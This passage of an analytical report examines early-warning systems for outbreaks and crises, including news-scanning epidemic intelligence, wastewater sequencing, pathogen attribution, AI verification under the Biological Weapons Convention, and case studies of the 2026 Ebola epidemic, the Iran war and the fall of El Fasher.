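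Older research has the same problem. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems*, from 2013, tested seven systems on outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu in people and animals. Individually, the systems detected 38% to 72% of the events and were on average 2.2 to 7.8 days ahead of the official reports. Together they detected 93% and were 10 days ahead. This shows the value of combining systems only for outbreaks that the authorities later confirmed, and combining the systems also combines their false alarms.

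Hindsight makes early signals seem clearer than they were. Once researchers know that a town had an outbreak, they can search the archive for the first article that mentions fever there. An analyst on the day would have seen that article among thousands of others, many of which also mentioned fever. A fair evaluation would record every alert at the time, follow up those that nobody confirmed, and give missed outbreaks a lead time of zero. RKI's evaluation came closest to this, because its staff recorded signals as they arrived. It also found that the team typically took two days to get a signal from the board into a report.

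Even a fast report may not change anything. Of the six RKI officers, five agreed that EIOS helps to detect threats early, but only two agreed that its signals lead to public health action. The officers disagreed partly over whether informing a ministry counts as action.

### Blind spots

Event-based surveillance works best where many people write about health in languages the software can read. HealthMap detected every flu outbreak in the United States but only 55% of those in India. Ganser and colleagues found that it did better in more developed countries. But it collected few reports from Germany and Sweden because it did not search for news in German or Swedish, a gap that is much easier to fix than the lack of a local press.

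The same limit applies to animal outbreaks, which typically enter official records about two weeks after they start. To find earlier signs, Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues had a language model classify more than 85,000 news articles in several languages across 28 European countries between 2021 and 2026. Such a system can give earlier warning only where journalists report on sick animals before the authorities do.

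Outbreaks can also go unnoticed where clinics do not test or report cases. In Nigeria, Thailand and Vietnam, laboratories confirmed so few flu cases that it was hard to tell when an outbreak had begun. If neither newspapers nor clinics report an outbreak, EIOS has nothing to find, and researchers have no record showing that it missed one. In these places, measured sensitivity can therefore be higher than true sensitivity. Testing wastewater or sequencing samples can help, but someone still has to collect the samples.

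Governments can also delay reporting outbreaks. PAHO's ability to warn other countries depends on its members notifying it promptly and openly, according to its *epidemic-intelligence* page. News coverage can put pressure on governments to report. At the World Organisation for Animal Health, information from EIOS now leads to roughly 10 to 15% of official reports of exceptional animal health events, according to a staff member quoted by WHO. But a government that controls the press can suppress both the official report and the article that would have prompted it. Ganser and colleagues found no sign that flu detection was worse in countries with less press freedom, but governments have little reason to hide seasonal flu.

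Most systems rely on checking whether several independent sources agree, but AI-written text can fake that agreement. A language model can turn one false rumour into ten articles with different wording, named hospitals and quotations from invented doctors. Software that looks for identical text will treat them as separate reports. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues considered measuring how many EIOS articles were hoaxes, but judged it difficult and left it out of their evaluation.

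A telephone call to the hospital would expose most of these fake reports, but checking a fake takes about as long as checking a real outbreak. Suppose a team receives 20 signals a day, 4 of them real, and has time to check all 20. If 20 convincing fakes also arrive each day and the team cannot tell which signals to check first, it will check only half of them and miss, on average, 2 of the 4 real outbreaks.

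## Finding new or deliberately made pathogens in samples and sequences

News scanning and clinic counts can find an outbreak only after people have fallen ill and someone has noticed a pattern. For a new pathogen, that can take weeks or much longer. Most people with a cough and a fever never get a laboratory test, and routine tests detect only one known pathogen or a short list of them. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo's 2026 Ebola outbreak, even an Ebola test missed the virus responsible. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Bradshaw's *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* concerns "stealth" pandemics of this kind, in which doctors see no strong sign that anything unusual is happening.

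Physical sampling can detect infections even when nobody sees a doctor, because infected people shed viruses into the sewers whether or not they feel ill. Scientists identified poliovirus in sewage as early as 1939. Most wastewater programmes today use PCR, which copies a specific stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is fast and cheap, but someone has to choose the stretch in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so nobody has to decide beforehand which pathogen to look for.

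### From sewage to an alert

At a treatment plant, a sampler typically collects small amounts of incoming sewage at intervals over 24 hours and mixes them together. One sample can represent more than a million people. Laboratory staff filter it and extract the DNA and RNA, and a sequencing machine reads billions of short fragments of this material in parallel. CASPER, an American network of laboratories that the non-profit SecureBio runs with partners, typically reads about a billion pairs of fragments per sample, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*.

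Software compares the fragments with known genomes. Nearly all the fragments come from bacteria, and most viruses in sewage infect bacteria, according to *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity*. In the data that Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues analysed in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, only 2.5 to 18 fragments per million came from viruses that infect people. At that rate, a billion fragments would include 2,500 to 18,000 from all human viruses together.

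The software can look for danger in two ways. The first is to flag any genetic sequence that is growing exponentially, as *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed. A pathogen spreading through a city should become more common each week, even if nobody has seen its genome before. But ordinary winter colds also spread this way, and chance can produce apparent growth. If the software tracks a million sequences and chance triggers a flag for one in 10,000 of them each week, analysts will get 100 false flags a week.

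The other way is to flag sequences that don't belong together, such as part of a human virus joined to DNA that laboratories use as a tool. SecureBio's software found a piece of the Covid-19 virus attached to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that scientists use to copy and carry genes. A short fragment doesn't show the rest of the genome, so SecureBio's detection team, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025), used this case to test software that extends a flagged fragment by finding others that overlap with it. The software recovered the surrounding sequence very well.

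Most oddities in sewage have innocent explanations. Grimm and colleagues could not rule out that some of their "HIV" fragments came from modified versions of the virus that laboratories use to insert genes into cells. In November 2025 CASPER detected an unusual mumps virus downstream from an international airport. It matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so it probably came from a traveller vaccinated shortly before the flight.

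### Where AI comes in

People used to review every flag, but the growing volume of data threatened to overwhelm them. SecureBio (2026) now gives the flagged fragments to general-purpose AI models, along with notes on each fragment, a tool for searching genetic databases and rules for judging the fragments. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the human workload by about 80%. SecureBio doesn't say how often the models wrongly dismiss a flag. Reviewers could estimate this by checking a random sample of dismissed flags, which would be worth doing continually because the system is built to find one rare event.

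Other developers train models directly on genetic sequences. *METAGENE-1* (2025) presents a model trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic code from American sewage. This data exposes the model to the usual mix of organisms, from which a new pathogen would have to stand out.

Omnii Defense, from the start-up Radical Numerics, gives a sequence a threat score between 0 and 1, based on how likely it is to be artificial and what it probably does. The model runs on a laptop. To test it on an unfamiliar virus, the developers removed Bundibugyo, a virus that causes Ebola disease, from the training data. The model still flagged 33% of Bundibugyo sequences, and 22% when they removed the virus's whole genus, according to Libero's *L'intelligenza artificiale può aiutare a creare armi biologiche, ma potrebbe anche fermarle*, an Italian article based on reporting by Wired.

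Flagging even 22% of a virus's fragments could be enough to detect it if a sample contained many of them, but false alarms are a problem. Suppose a sample of a billion fragments includes 100 from a new virus, and a model flags 22 of these but also one in every 10,000 harmless fragments. Analysts would receive 22 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. The model would be much more useful on a sample from a patient with an unexplained illness, where there is already reason to suspect a pathogen.

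### How many people must be infected first

Grimm and colleagues combined sewage data from four research projects, 481 samples in all, with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. Their model treats a virus's share of the fragments as proportional to the number of new infections. The total number of viral fragments collected since an outbreak began is then

*k* = *N* × *R* × *I*

where *N* is the number of fragments read each week, *R* is the virus's share of them in a week when 1% of people become infected, and *I* is the percentage of people infected so far. For the Covid-19 virus, *R* ranged from 3.8 in 10 billion to 2.4 in 10 million, depending on the project. The table shows what this implies for a city that reads a billion fragments a week, if an alert requires 10, 100 or 1,000 fragments from the virus.

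| Project | Viral fragments for each 1% infected | Infected at 10 fragments | Infected at 100 fragments | Infected at 1,000 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 240 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Least sensitive | 0.4 | 26% | Never | Never |

In a city of a million people, 0.04% is about 400 infections and 0.4% is about 4,000. If infections double every week, waiting for 100 fragments instead of 10 delays the alert by more than three weeks. A few fragments are enough to recognise a familiar virus, but showing that an unknown sequence is becoming more common takes many more. Detection is therefore slowest for the unfamiliar pathogens that metagenomic sequencing is meant to find.

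Reading more fragments allows earlier detection but costs more. To collect 100 fragments before 0.01% of people had been infected, the most sensitive project would have had to read about 42 billion a week. At $1,000 per billion, roughly the current price, a single site would cost $2.2 million a year. Based on the least sensitive project's results, it would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Grimm and colleagues suspect that laboratory methods and differences between sewer systems explain much of the gap, so careful choice of method could matter more than the number of sites.

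In enrichment, laboratory staff add probes that pull out the genetic material of about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues estimate that this makes it 24 to 29 times cheaper to detect a virus like the one that causes Covid-19 by the time 0.01% of people have been infected, which would cut the $2.2 million from the example to less than $100,000. However, enrichment may make it harder to find unknown pathogens. A health ministry on a small budget therefore has to choose whether to monitor familiar viruses well or all pathogens poorly.

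Some viruses barely show up in sewage. Influenza was absent or nearly absent from the unenriched data. Even after enrichment, one project found influenza A in only 13 of 266 samples, although this was partly because very few people had flu at the time.

Nasal swabs can fill part of this gap because they contain far less unrelated material. SecureBio's programme in Boston was collecting 300 to 800 a week in late 2025. If a share *q* of the population is infected, the chance of detecting the virus in at least one of 500 swabs is 1 − (1 − *q*)^500, assuming that infected people are as likely as anyone else to give a swab and that sequencing always finds the virus. This chance is 63% when 0.2% of people are infected and 95% when 0.6% are. Swabs can therefore compete with unenriched sewage as a way to detect a respiratory virus, but staff have to approach hundreds of people every week.

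Wastewater from aircraft toilets is another option. It covers long-distance travellers, who can carry a new virus between continents within a day. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) describes SecureBio's comparison of aircraft wastewater with city sewage, carried out with Ginkgo Biosecurity and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Human viruses made up a much larger share of the fragments from aircraft, which should reduce the sequencing needed. The result is preliminary, and SecureBio is trying to get more samples.

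### What the pilots have found

CASPER has produced the largest body of evidence. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) covers 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. Another American group, Lungfish, expanded from one site to weekly sampling at 30 sites in 11 states. Britain's health security agency began developing its own methods in 2025.

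CASPER's most impressive result is the detection of a single measles case in an area with more than a million people. One case in a million is about 400 times lower than the 0.04% in the table. Measles is a known virus, so a trace was enough to identify it, and chance may also have helped. CASPER had detected measles 21 times by March 2026, which shows that detection is possible, but SecureBio acknowledges that sensitivity remains unknown until someone counts the measles cases that CASPER missed at its other sites.

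CASPER's fastest warning so far reached a local health department on 16 March 2026, seven days after staff collected the sample. SecureBio believes it can cut this to five days and, with heavy investment, to three. If cases double weekly, cutting the time from seven days to three would mean a third fewer cases when the department hears of the outbreak. The department would still not know who was infected, because a sewage sample can be traced only to an area. It would probably need a PCR test for the new virus to find cases, and SecureBio is also looking for ways to have one ready sooner.

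The viruses SecureBio reports finding were all familiar, including measles, mumps, common colds and flu. Researchers cannot wait for a new pandemic to test a pilot, but they could add harmless artificial sequences to some samples, in amounts that increase from week to week, without telling the analysts. This would measure how often the pilot misses a sequence and how long it takes to detect one. It would not show whether a health department would act on a warning about a virus that had not yet made anyone visibly ill.

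### Warnings of a deliberate attack

Too few biological attacks have occurred to test any detector properly. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, mentions only two, at a salad bar and in a subway car, though this leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. In the salad-bar attack, in 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials found the outbreak quickly through ordinary case reports, but took about a year to establish that it was deliberate. Sequencing the bacteria would not have helped much, because they were a natural strain.

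BioWatch, an American programme, has tested the air in large cities for a short list of dangerous germs since 2003. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that the programme had produced 149 positive results, none of them linked to an attack. Some natural soil bacteria are closely related to the germs on the list and can trigger false alarms.

Tests for genetic engineering would also raise mostly false alarms if engineered pathogens are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 investigated outbreaks involves an engineered pathogen, and that a model recognises 90% of engineered pathogens and wrongly flags 1% of natural ones. It would raise about 11 false alarms for every true one. An alarm would still justify sequencing more samples and questioning nearby laboratories, but not accusing anyone.

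A warning might also come before a pathogen is released. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for sequences from dangerous pathogens, and investigators can follow up on orders that fail the check. The US has recently imposed new rules on DNA orders, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

### Who made it

Genetic engineers tend to reuse favourite parts and join them in characteristic ways, so a model trained on many laboratories' designs can guess which laboratory made a new one. In 2020 Ethan Alley and colleagues reported that a neural network picked the right laboratory out of more than 1,300 in 70% of cases. The best entries in a later public competition raised this by about 10 percentage points.

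These figures would not apply to an attack. The researchers tested the models on plasmids that laboratories had openly shared, not on pathogens, and the right laboratory was always in the data. A secret weapons programme's laboratory would probably be missing. If it had a 50% chance of being included, a model with 80% accuracy would name it at most 40% of the time. In the other cases the model would name an innocent laboratory, unless it could answer "none of these". The models are more useful for narrowing a long list of suspects, which investigators can then check against travel records, purchases and witnesses.

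Past investigations were difficult even with physical evidence. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) lists the anthrax letters, Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak and Covid-19 as cases whose origins investigators struggled to determine. In the British case, the genome pointed to a strain used at one research site, but two organisations there were working with it. The FBI blamed a scientist at an army laboratory for the anthrax letters, but a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax had come from.

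A mistaken finding could start a war. In 1998 the US destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, partly because of a soil sample. Lewis writes that the US suspected biological weapons, but American officials had said that the soil contained an ingredient of the nerve gas VX. Many experts later doubted the evidence. Faked evidence is also a danger. Vogel warns in *AI and bio threat assessments* that people can exploit the weaknesses of AI systems to generate flawed information.

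The cost-loss rule for early warning also applies to retaliation. If punishing an innocent state does *H* of harm and punishing the guilty one does *B* of good, retaliation is worthwhile only when the probability of guilt is above *H* / (*H* + *B*). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, far more certainty than a genetic match can provide. Supporters of better attribution value it as a deterrent, because attackers may hold back if they expect to be caught (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, *Deterrence by Resilience*, 2026), but this works only if accusations are usually right.

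Doctors don't need to know who is responsible for an outbreak before they treat and isolate patients. A government can therefore respond to the disease immediately, on weak evidence, and take months to decide whether to accuse anyone. A single alert that covers both the disease and its suspected source, such as "engineered virus, probably from country X", would pressure leaders to make both decisions at the same speed.

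### The American proposal for AI verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no formal system for checking whether members comply. The US rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

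The White House and the State Department published no plan to go with the speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an account by a long-time observer of the treaty. The main official follow-up was a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed as topics what AI is, how it can help combat biological weapons, and what this means for the treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states complete their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect incidents early and trace their source. He said AI might eventually support verification too, but when he returned to the subject at the end, he called for new thinking and did not mention AI. No official design for the system appears to have followed.

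Supporters see the proposal as a political opening more than a finished idea. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urges the treaty's members to use the unexpected attention instead of analysing the proposal's details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but could improve how they collect and compare information. For instance, software might flag a laboratory that has published research on a dangerous pathogen but is missing from its country's declaration. An official could then ask about the omission, which might be a clerical error.

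The doubts are mostly about things that leave no data. Vogel notes that AI works with recorded information, while past weapons programmes also depended on practical skills that nobody wrote down. AI is also poor at inferring why a state is doing particular research. Lewis adds that remote verification is difficult without the state's consent, because so much of the equipment has peaceful uses. Earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries. Even with better software, someone would have to visit and take a sample to find out what is inside a fermentation tank.

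Permission for such visits depends on diplomacy, which is moving slowly. Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting in December 2025, so the meeting lasted one day instead of three. A working group is trying to agree on recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left to finish its report, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The recommendations then go to the treaty's review conference in 2027.

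## Crises of recent years: what was flagged and what was done

Unlike forecast scores and laboratory pilots, case histories can show whether anyone acts on a warning, if they date the signal, the check, the decision and the result. A warning may fail because nobody notices the danger (detection), a check comes late or gives the wrong answer (verification), the people in charge choose not to act (decision), or they lack the staff, money or access to act (means).

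### The 2026 Ebola epidemic

BEACON, the outbreak-reporting network at Boston University, reported four unexplained illnesses in Africa between 9 March and 22 April 2026. All four looked like viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026, *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*).

| BEACON's report | Place | Illness | Tests |
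|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Beni, North Kivu, Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | One suspected case of Ebola | Results never published |
| 10 March | Bulape, Kasaï, DRC | One death after vomiting blood; several neighbours with similar symptoms | Ebola test negative, according to unofficial reports |
| 30 March | Mpanda, Burundi, near the DRC border | 35 people ill, 5 dead | Negative for more than 200 pathogens; sequencing pending |
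| 22 April | Kapoeta East, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola virus and three other viruses |

Investigators looked into each case, but no authority published a cause. Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that any of the four was part of the epidemic that followed. Kasaï is far from where the epidemic began, and the Burundi cluster produced no further cases. The reports were also easy to overlook, because at its usual rate of about six a day, BEACON would have published some 270 reports from around the world in those 45 days.

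None of the four came from Ituri, the north-eastern province where the epidemic probably started, although the virus was very likely already spreading there. WHO's director for Africa, Mohamed Janabi, said in August that genetic sequencing pointed to a start in February and that some early cases had been mistaken for malaria or typhoid, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). A simulation by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supports this. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) puts the first human infection at about 19 February if 50 people had died by 24 May, or 29 January if 200 had.

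People in Ituri may have noticed signs of the Ebola outbreak in March. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) cites a Red Cross report of widespread fear in Mongbwalu, a mining area, after a series of deaths since 30 March. The report traced the deaths to a body that mourners had moved from one coffin to another. The health minister gave a similar account of a funeral in late April, so the March date is uncertain. Nobody has shown that the virus caused those deaths.

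The official record begins with a health worker in Bunia, Ituri's capital. The dates below come mainly from WHO (2026) and Magome's (2026) timeline in *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say*.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Signal | The health worker falls ill or dies (accounts differ) |
| 30 April | Check | The laboratory in Bunia tests the first samples and finds no Ebola virus |
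| 5 May | Signal | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu that has killed four health workers in four days |
| 13 May | Check | A rapid response team investigates in Mongbwalu and Rwampara |
| 14–15 May | Check | The national laboratory in Kinshasa finds Bundibugyo virus in 8 of 13 samples |
| 15 May | Decision | The DRC declares an outbreak, with 246 suspected cases |
| 17 May | Decision | WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern |

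The check on 30 April failed because the machine in Bunia, a GeneXpert, tests for the species of Ebola virus behind most earlier outbreaks and cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. GeneXpert is also the most widely used test outside central laboratories, according to MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026). Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads the national laboratory, said in WNYC's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough* that further samples also tested negative in Bunia before officials sent some to Kinshasa, hundreds of miles away.

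A negative result from such a test should have increased suspicion of a rarer species. Suppose doctors give the common species a 20% chance, rarer ones 5% and other diseases 75%. A reliable negative result rules out the common species, so the chance of a rarer one rises from 5% to just over 6% (5 in 80). Reading the result as "not Ebola" wrongly treats that chance as zero.

Fifteen days passed between the first negative tests and the confirmation. Confirmed cases in the DRC rose from 363 to 896 over another 15-day period, from 2 to 17 June. Wider testing probably explains some of that rise, but the increase suggests that the delay could have roughly doubled the number of patients. The investigation was also slow, as WHO's guide for emergencies allows 24 hours to verify a signal and the team reached Mongbwalu eight days after the alert. Fighting restricts travel in the province. WHO called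 the time from the health worker's first symptoms to confirmation a "four-week detection gap", although the dates it gives are 19 days apart. The gap was about twelve weeks if counted from mid-February.

The formal decisions came quickly. The DRC declared the outbreak on the day it was confirmed, and WHO's statement declaring a global emergency, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), followed two days later, although WHO's outbreak notice dates the decision to 16 May. WHO advised every country to keep its borders open. The United States nevertheless bars anyone who has been in the DRC in the previous 21 days from commercial flights to the United States, according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Deaths Pass 6,000 as Cases Climb* (2026).

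After that, the response ran short of resources. By 2 December the DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in 69 health zones (local health districts) across eight provinces, according to the December edition of WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African epidemic of 2014–16 was larger. Health teams were following up 79% to 84% of listed contacts, against a target of 95%. But only 15% of new patients had been listed as contacts, according to Reuters' *Congo's Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*, so meeting the target would still leave most chains of infection untraced.

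The shortages had several causes. Unpaid health workers went on strike, and protective gear ran out. In November, fighting near a hospital trapped WHO staff in a maternity ward for more than 24 hours. The international president of Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, said many front-line responders had "empty hands and empty pockets" despite the large sums donors had provided. Jean Kaseya, the head of the African Union's health agency, called the coordination between the DRC and donors "a collective failure", according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026). This species also has no approved vaccine or treatment, so the epidemic would have been hard to control even with an early warning and a well-funded response.

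### Predicting where Ebola would spread next

Once officials knew about the epidemic, they could use data to predict its course. Mooring and colleagues simulated it up to 22 August. If health workers isolated 20% of patients, 85% of the simulations reached 10,000 cases. If they isolated 70%, only 6% of the simulations reached that number, and 90% stayed below 2,000 deaths. The actual count on 22 August was 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), a bulletin from ESCMID, a European society of infectious-disease specialists.

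The number of cases fits the optimistic scenario, but the number of deaths is higher than in nine out of ten of its simulations. The model is hard to judge from these figures because nobody knows what share of patients health workers isolated, and the count leaves out people who died without a test. Satellite images analysed by Reuters suggest that the official death toll is far too low in two of the worst-hit areas. The model also did not account for people starting to avoid the sick.

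Flowminder, a Swedish non-profit, tried to identify the places most at risk with a method that requires access to phone records but no AI. The records came from Vodacom, the country's largest operator, and show which mast a phone connects to. *Population movements from Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara* (2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of anonymous subscribers who had been in the three original zones between 3 and 23 April, and counts how many of them appeared in each of the other zones over the next month.

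Flowminder first published the ranking on 28 May. By 1 June, 8 of its top 10 zones and 14 of its top 20 had confirmed cases. Some already had cases when the ranking came out, so these figures overstate how well it predicted the spread. However, no more than 8 zones in the top 30 had cases on 27 May, so at least 6 of the top 20 had their first confirmed case within the next five days. One was Lita, the most popular destination, which had reported no cases at all. Flowminder had recommended reviewing how well surveillance worked there. The ranking placed Goma and Miti Murhesa only 45th and 127th, although both were already affected.

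Flowminder's update, *Supporting surveillance and response priorities for the 2026 DRC Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), came out on 29 June. By then, all of the top ten destinations for travellers from Ituri had cases, as did 21 of the top 30, compared with 6 of those ranked 31st to 60th. This shows that the virus had spread along travel routes, but for most of the top 30 zones the ranking was no longer a prediction, because they already had cases.

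The zones that later reported their first cases provide a better test. The August edition of WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists six zones that reported their first cases between 14 and 26 August. Flowminder's second list, of destinations of travellers from three affected zones in North Kivu, included four of them.

| Newly affected zone | Province | Rank among destinations from North Kivu |
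|---|---|---|
| Mutwanga | North Kivu | 8 |
| Manguredjipa | North Kivu | 18 |
| Biena | North Kivu | 24 |
| Tshopo | Tshopo | 46 |
| Ganga | Bas-Uélé | Not in the top 90 |
| Viadana | Bas-Uélé | Not in the top 90 |

Three of the six zones were in the top 30. At most 16 of those 30 had still been free of confirmed cases in late June, and choosing 16 unaffected zones at random from the whole country would have found about 0.2 of the six on average. But all three are in North Kivu, the province the travellers set out from, so watching the nearest zones might have done as well. Flowminder's reports do not make this comparison. Flowminder also excluded 79 of the country's 519 zones from its first analysis because of poor data, and Vodacom has only about 35% of the market.

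Phone records could add most in distant places. Kisangani, a river port far west of the epidemic, rose from 31st to 22nd among destinations from Ituri and ranked 17th among destinations from North Kivu. According to Reuters' *Health officials turn to mobile-phone data to track Ebola spread in Congo* (2026), Olivier Le Polain, a senior WHO epidemiologist, said the data showed a significant risk by mid-June. He said WHO strengthened its operations in the city before the first cases appeared there. This is a rare example of a data-based warning that led to action in advance. Whether the preparations slowed the virus is unknown.

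A WHO model was less successful. In late June it gave a 70% chance that a case would appear in Kinshasa, the capital, by the end of September. No case had appeared there by 26 November, judging by the list of affected provinces in Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). This one miss is weak evidence against the model, since well-calibrated 70% forecasts are wrong 30% of the time.

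For most of the epidemic's first three months, the failure was in detection. From 30 April to 15 May it was in verification, and since then the main problem has been a shortage of resources.

### The Iran war

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, after weeks of visible danger. Iran and Israel had fought a 12-day war in June 2025, in which the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In January 2026 Iran's government killed protesters in more than 140 towns and cities. In mid-January the United States began its largest military build-up in the region since 2003, and negotiations resumed in early February.

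ACLED's *Iran and the US are back on the edge of war* (2026) was the clearest warning published before the attack, appearing one day earlier, on 27 February. ACLED's analysts called the risk of war "exceptionally high" but said war was not inevitable. They cited an estimate that the United States had sent 40% to 50% of its deployable air power. They expected Iran to respond with missiles, attacks on American bases and disruption at sea, all of which happened.

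The analysts were less accurate about the scale of the war. They thought the American forces were better suited to short punitive strikes than to a long campaign, although they warned that a limited war could get out of control. In early June an Arab News article was still discussing how long Iran's government could fight on. Because the analysts gave no probability, nobody can score their forecast. "Exceptionally high" could mean 40% to one reader and 90% to another, and that difference could change whether an airline reroutes its flights or an embassy sends staff home.

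Other forecasts have appeared in discussions of the war, but some of them date from after it began.

| Forecaster | When it made the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| PRIO, using VIEWS | December 2025 | Iran not among the ten countries with the most expected battle deaths in 2026 |
| RAND | February 2026 | 20% chance that Iran's regime would fall by the end of the year |
| ACLED | 27 February 2026 | "Exceptionally high" risk of war |
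| Language models tested by Li and colleagues | After the war began, with news up to 27 February | Open conflict likely, according to most models |
| Verisk Maplecroft | After the war began, with data from about mid-January | 66% chance of war |

RAND's figure was for regime change, not war. Iran's absence from PRIO's list is a forecasting error only if Iran has more battle deaths in 2026 than the tenth country on the list. Its absence also does not show that VIEWS gave war a low probability.

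The 66% comes from Verisk Maplecroft, a risk consultancy whose new index estimates the chance of war in a country over the next 12 months. *Citigroup Inc. and Morgan Stanley Turn To Predictive War Models* (Prior, 2026) reports Verisk's claim that the index "would have indicated" this figure about six weeks before the war. The model was trained on data from 1995 to 2022, which did not include the war. But the company knew about the war when it chose this example, and the figure did not exist before the war, so no client could have acted on it.

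Judging the index would require its scores for every country on the same date. If it gave 30 countries a risk of about 66% and was well calibrated, about 20 of them would be at war within a year. If only three were, Iran would be a lucky hit and 27 of the warnings would be false alarms. Iran was also easy to predict, since it had fought a war only seven months earlier.

Verisk says a separate model has correctly predicted six of the seven government collapses since October 2023, but Prior's article also does not mention how many governments the model wrongly expected to fall. One of the six was the collapse of Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela, which a Verisk analyst explained by citing economic problems and a history of instability. American troops seized Maduro in a raid, so the prediction may have been right for the wrong reason.

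Markets provide little evidence of foresight. Arab News reported Polymarket odds on the fall of Iran's government, but the odds it reported start on the first day of the war. Insurers at Lloyd's of London quoted war-risk premiums of up to 1% of a ship's value per voyage, or $1 million for a $100 million tanker, but they did so shortly after the war had begun.

Anyone could see the build-up, so detection did not fail. Verifying the threat was impossible for the reason Gartzke gave, that a build-up may be a bluff. The outcome depended on a decision by the people who were considering the war. ACLED's analysts noted that the forces in place allowed rapid action at the president's discretion. A warning that the United States might attack Iran gave the American government no new information. It was useful mainly to others, such as Gulf states, airlines and shipowners, who could protect themselves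 but had little power to prevent the attack.

### El Fasher

By the end of 2023, El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, was the only big city in Darfur that Sudan's army still held. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army since April of that year, had taken the others. In one of them, El Geneina, RSF fighters and allied militias had killed thousands of people, mostly from the Masalit ethnic group, so analysts had a recent precedent for what might happen in El Fasher.

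Warnings reached top officials early. In April 2024, as the RSF closed in, the American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, warned publicly that El Fasher was on the brink of a large-scale massacre. On 13 June 2024 the UN Security Council demanded that the RSF end its siege. The resolution provided no troops to enforce the demand, and the joint UN and African Union peacekeeping mission in Darfur had closed at the end of 2020.

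Later that year, British officials considered four options for protecting civilians in Sudan. They chose the least ambitious, which was to give extra money to the Red Cross and other organisations, according to a review by Britain's aid watchdog. The watchdog attributed the choice to limits on money and staff.

In April 2025 the RSF overran Zamzam, a camp for displaced people just outside El Fasher, and killed hundreds. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab then tracked the siege of the city using satellite images. On 28 August it reported that the RSF had built more than 31 km of earth walls around El Fasher since May. The walls made it much harder for food to get in and for people to get out. The UN estimated that about 260,000 civilians were still inside. The lab published its findings and briefed diplomats, so governments could know about the walls without secret intelligence. On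 2 October the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for urgent action to prevent large-scale, ethnically driven atrocities.

The city fell on 26 October 2025. Within two days the lab had found clusters of objects the size of human bodies in new images, along with reddish patches on the ground. WHO reported the killing of more than 460 people at a maternity hospital. In February 2026 the UN's human rights office said it had documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the attack. The responses governments could agree on came after the killing. In November 2025 the UN Human Rights Council ordered an investigation, and the EU imposed sanctions on the RSF's deputy leader.

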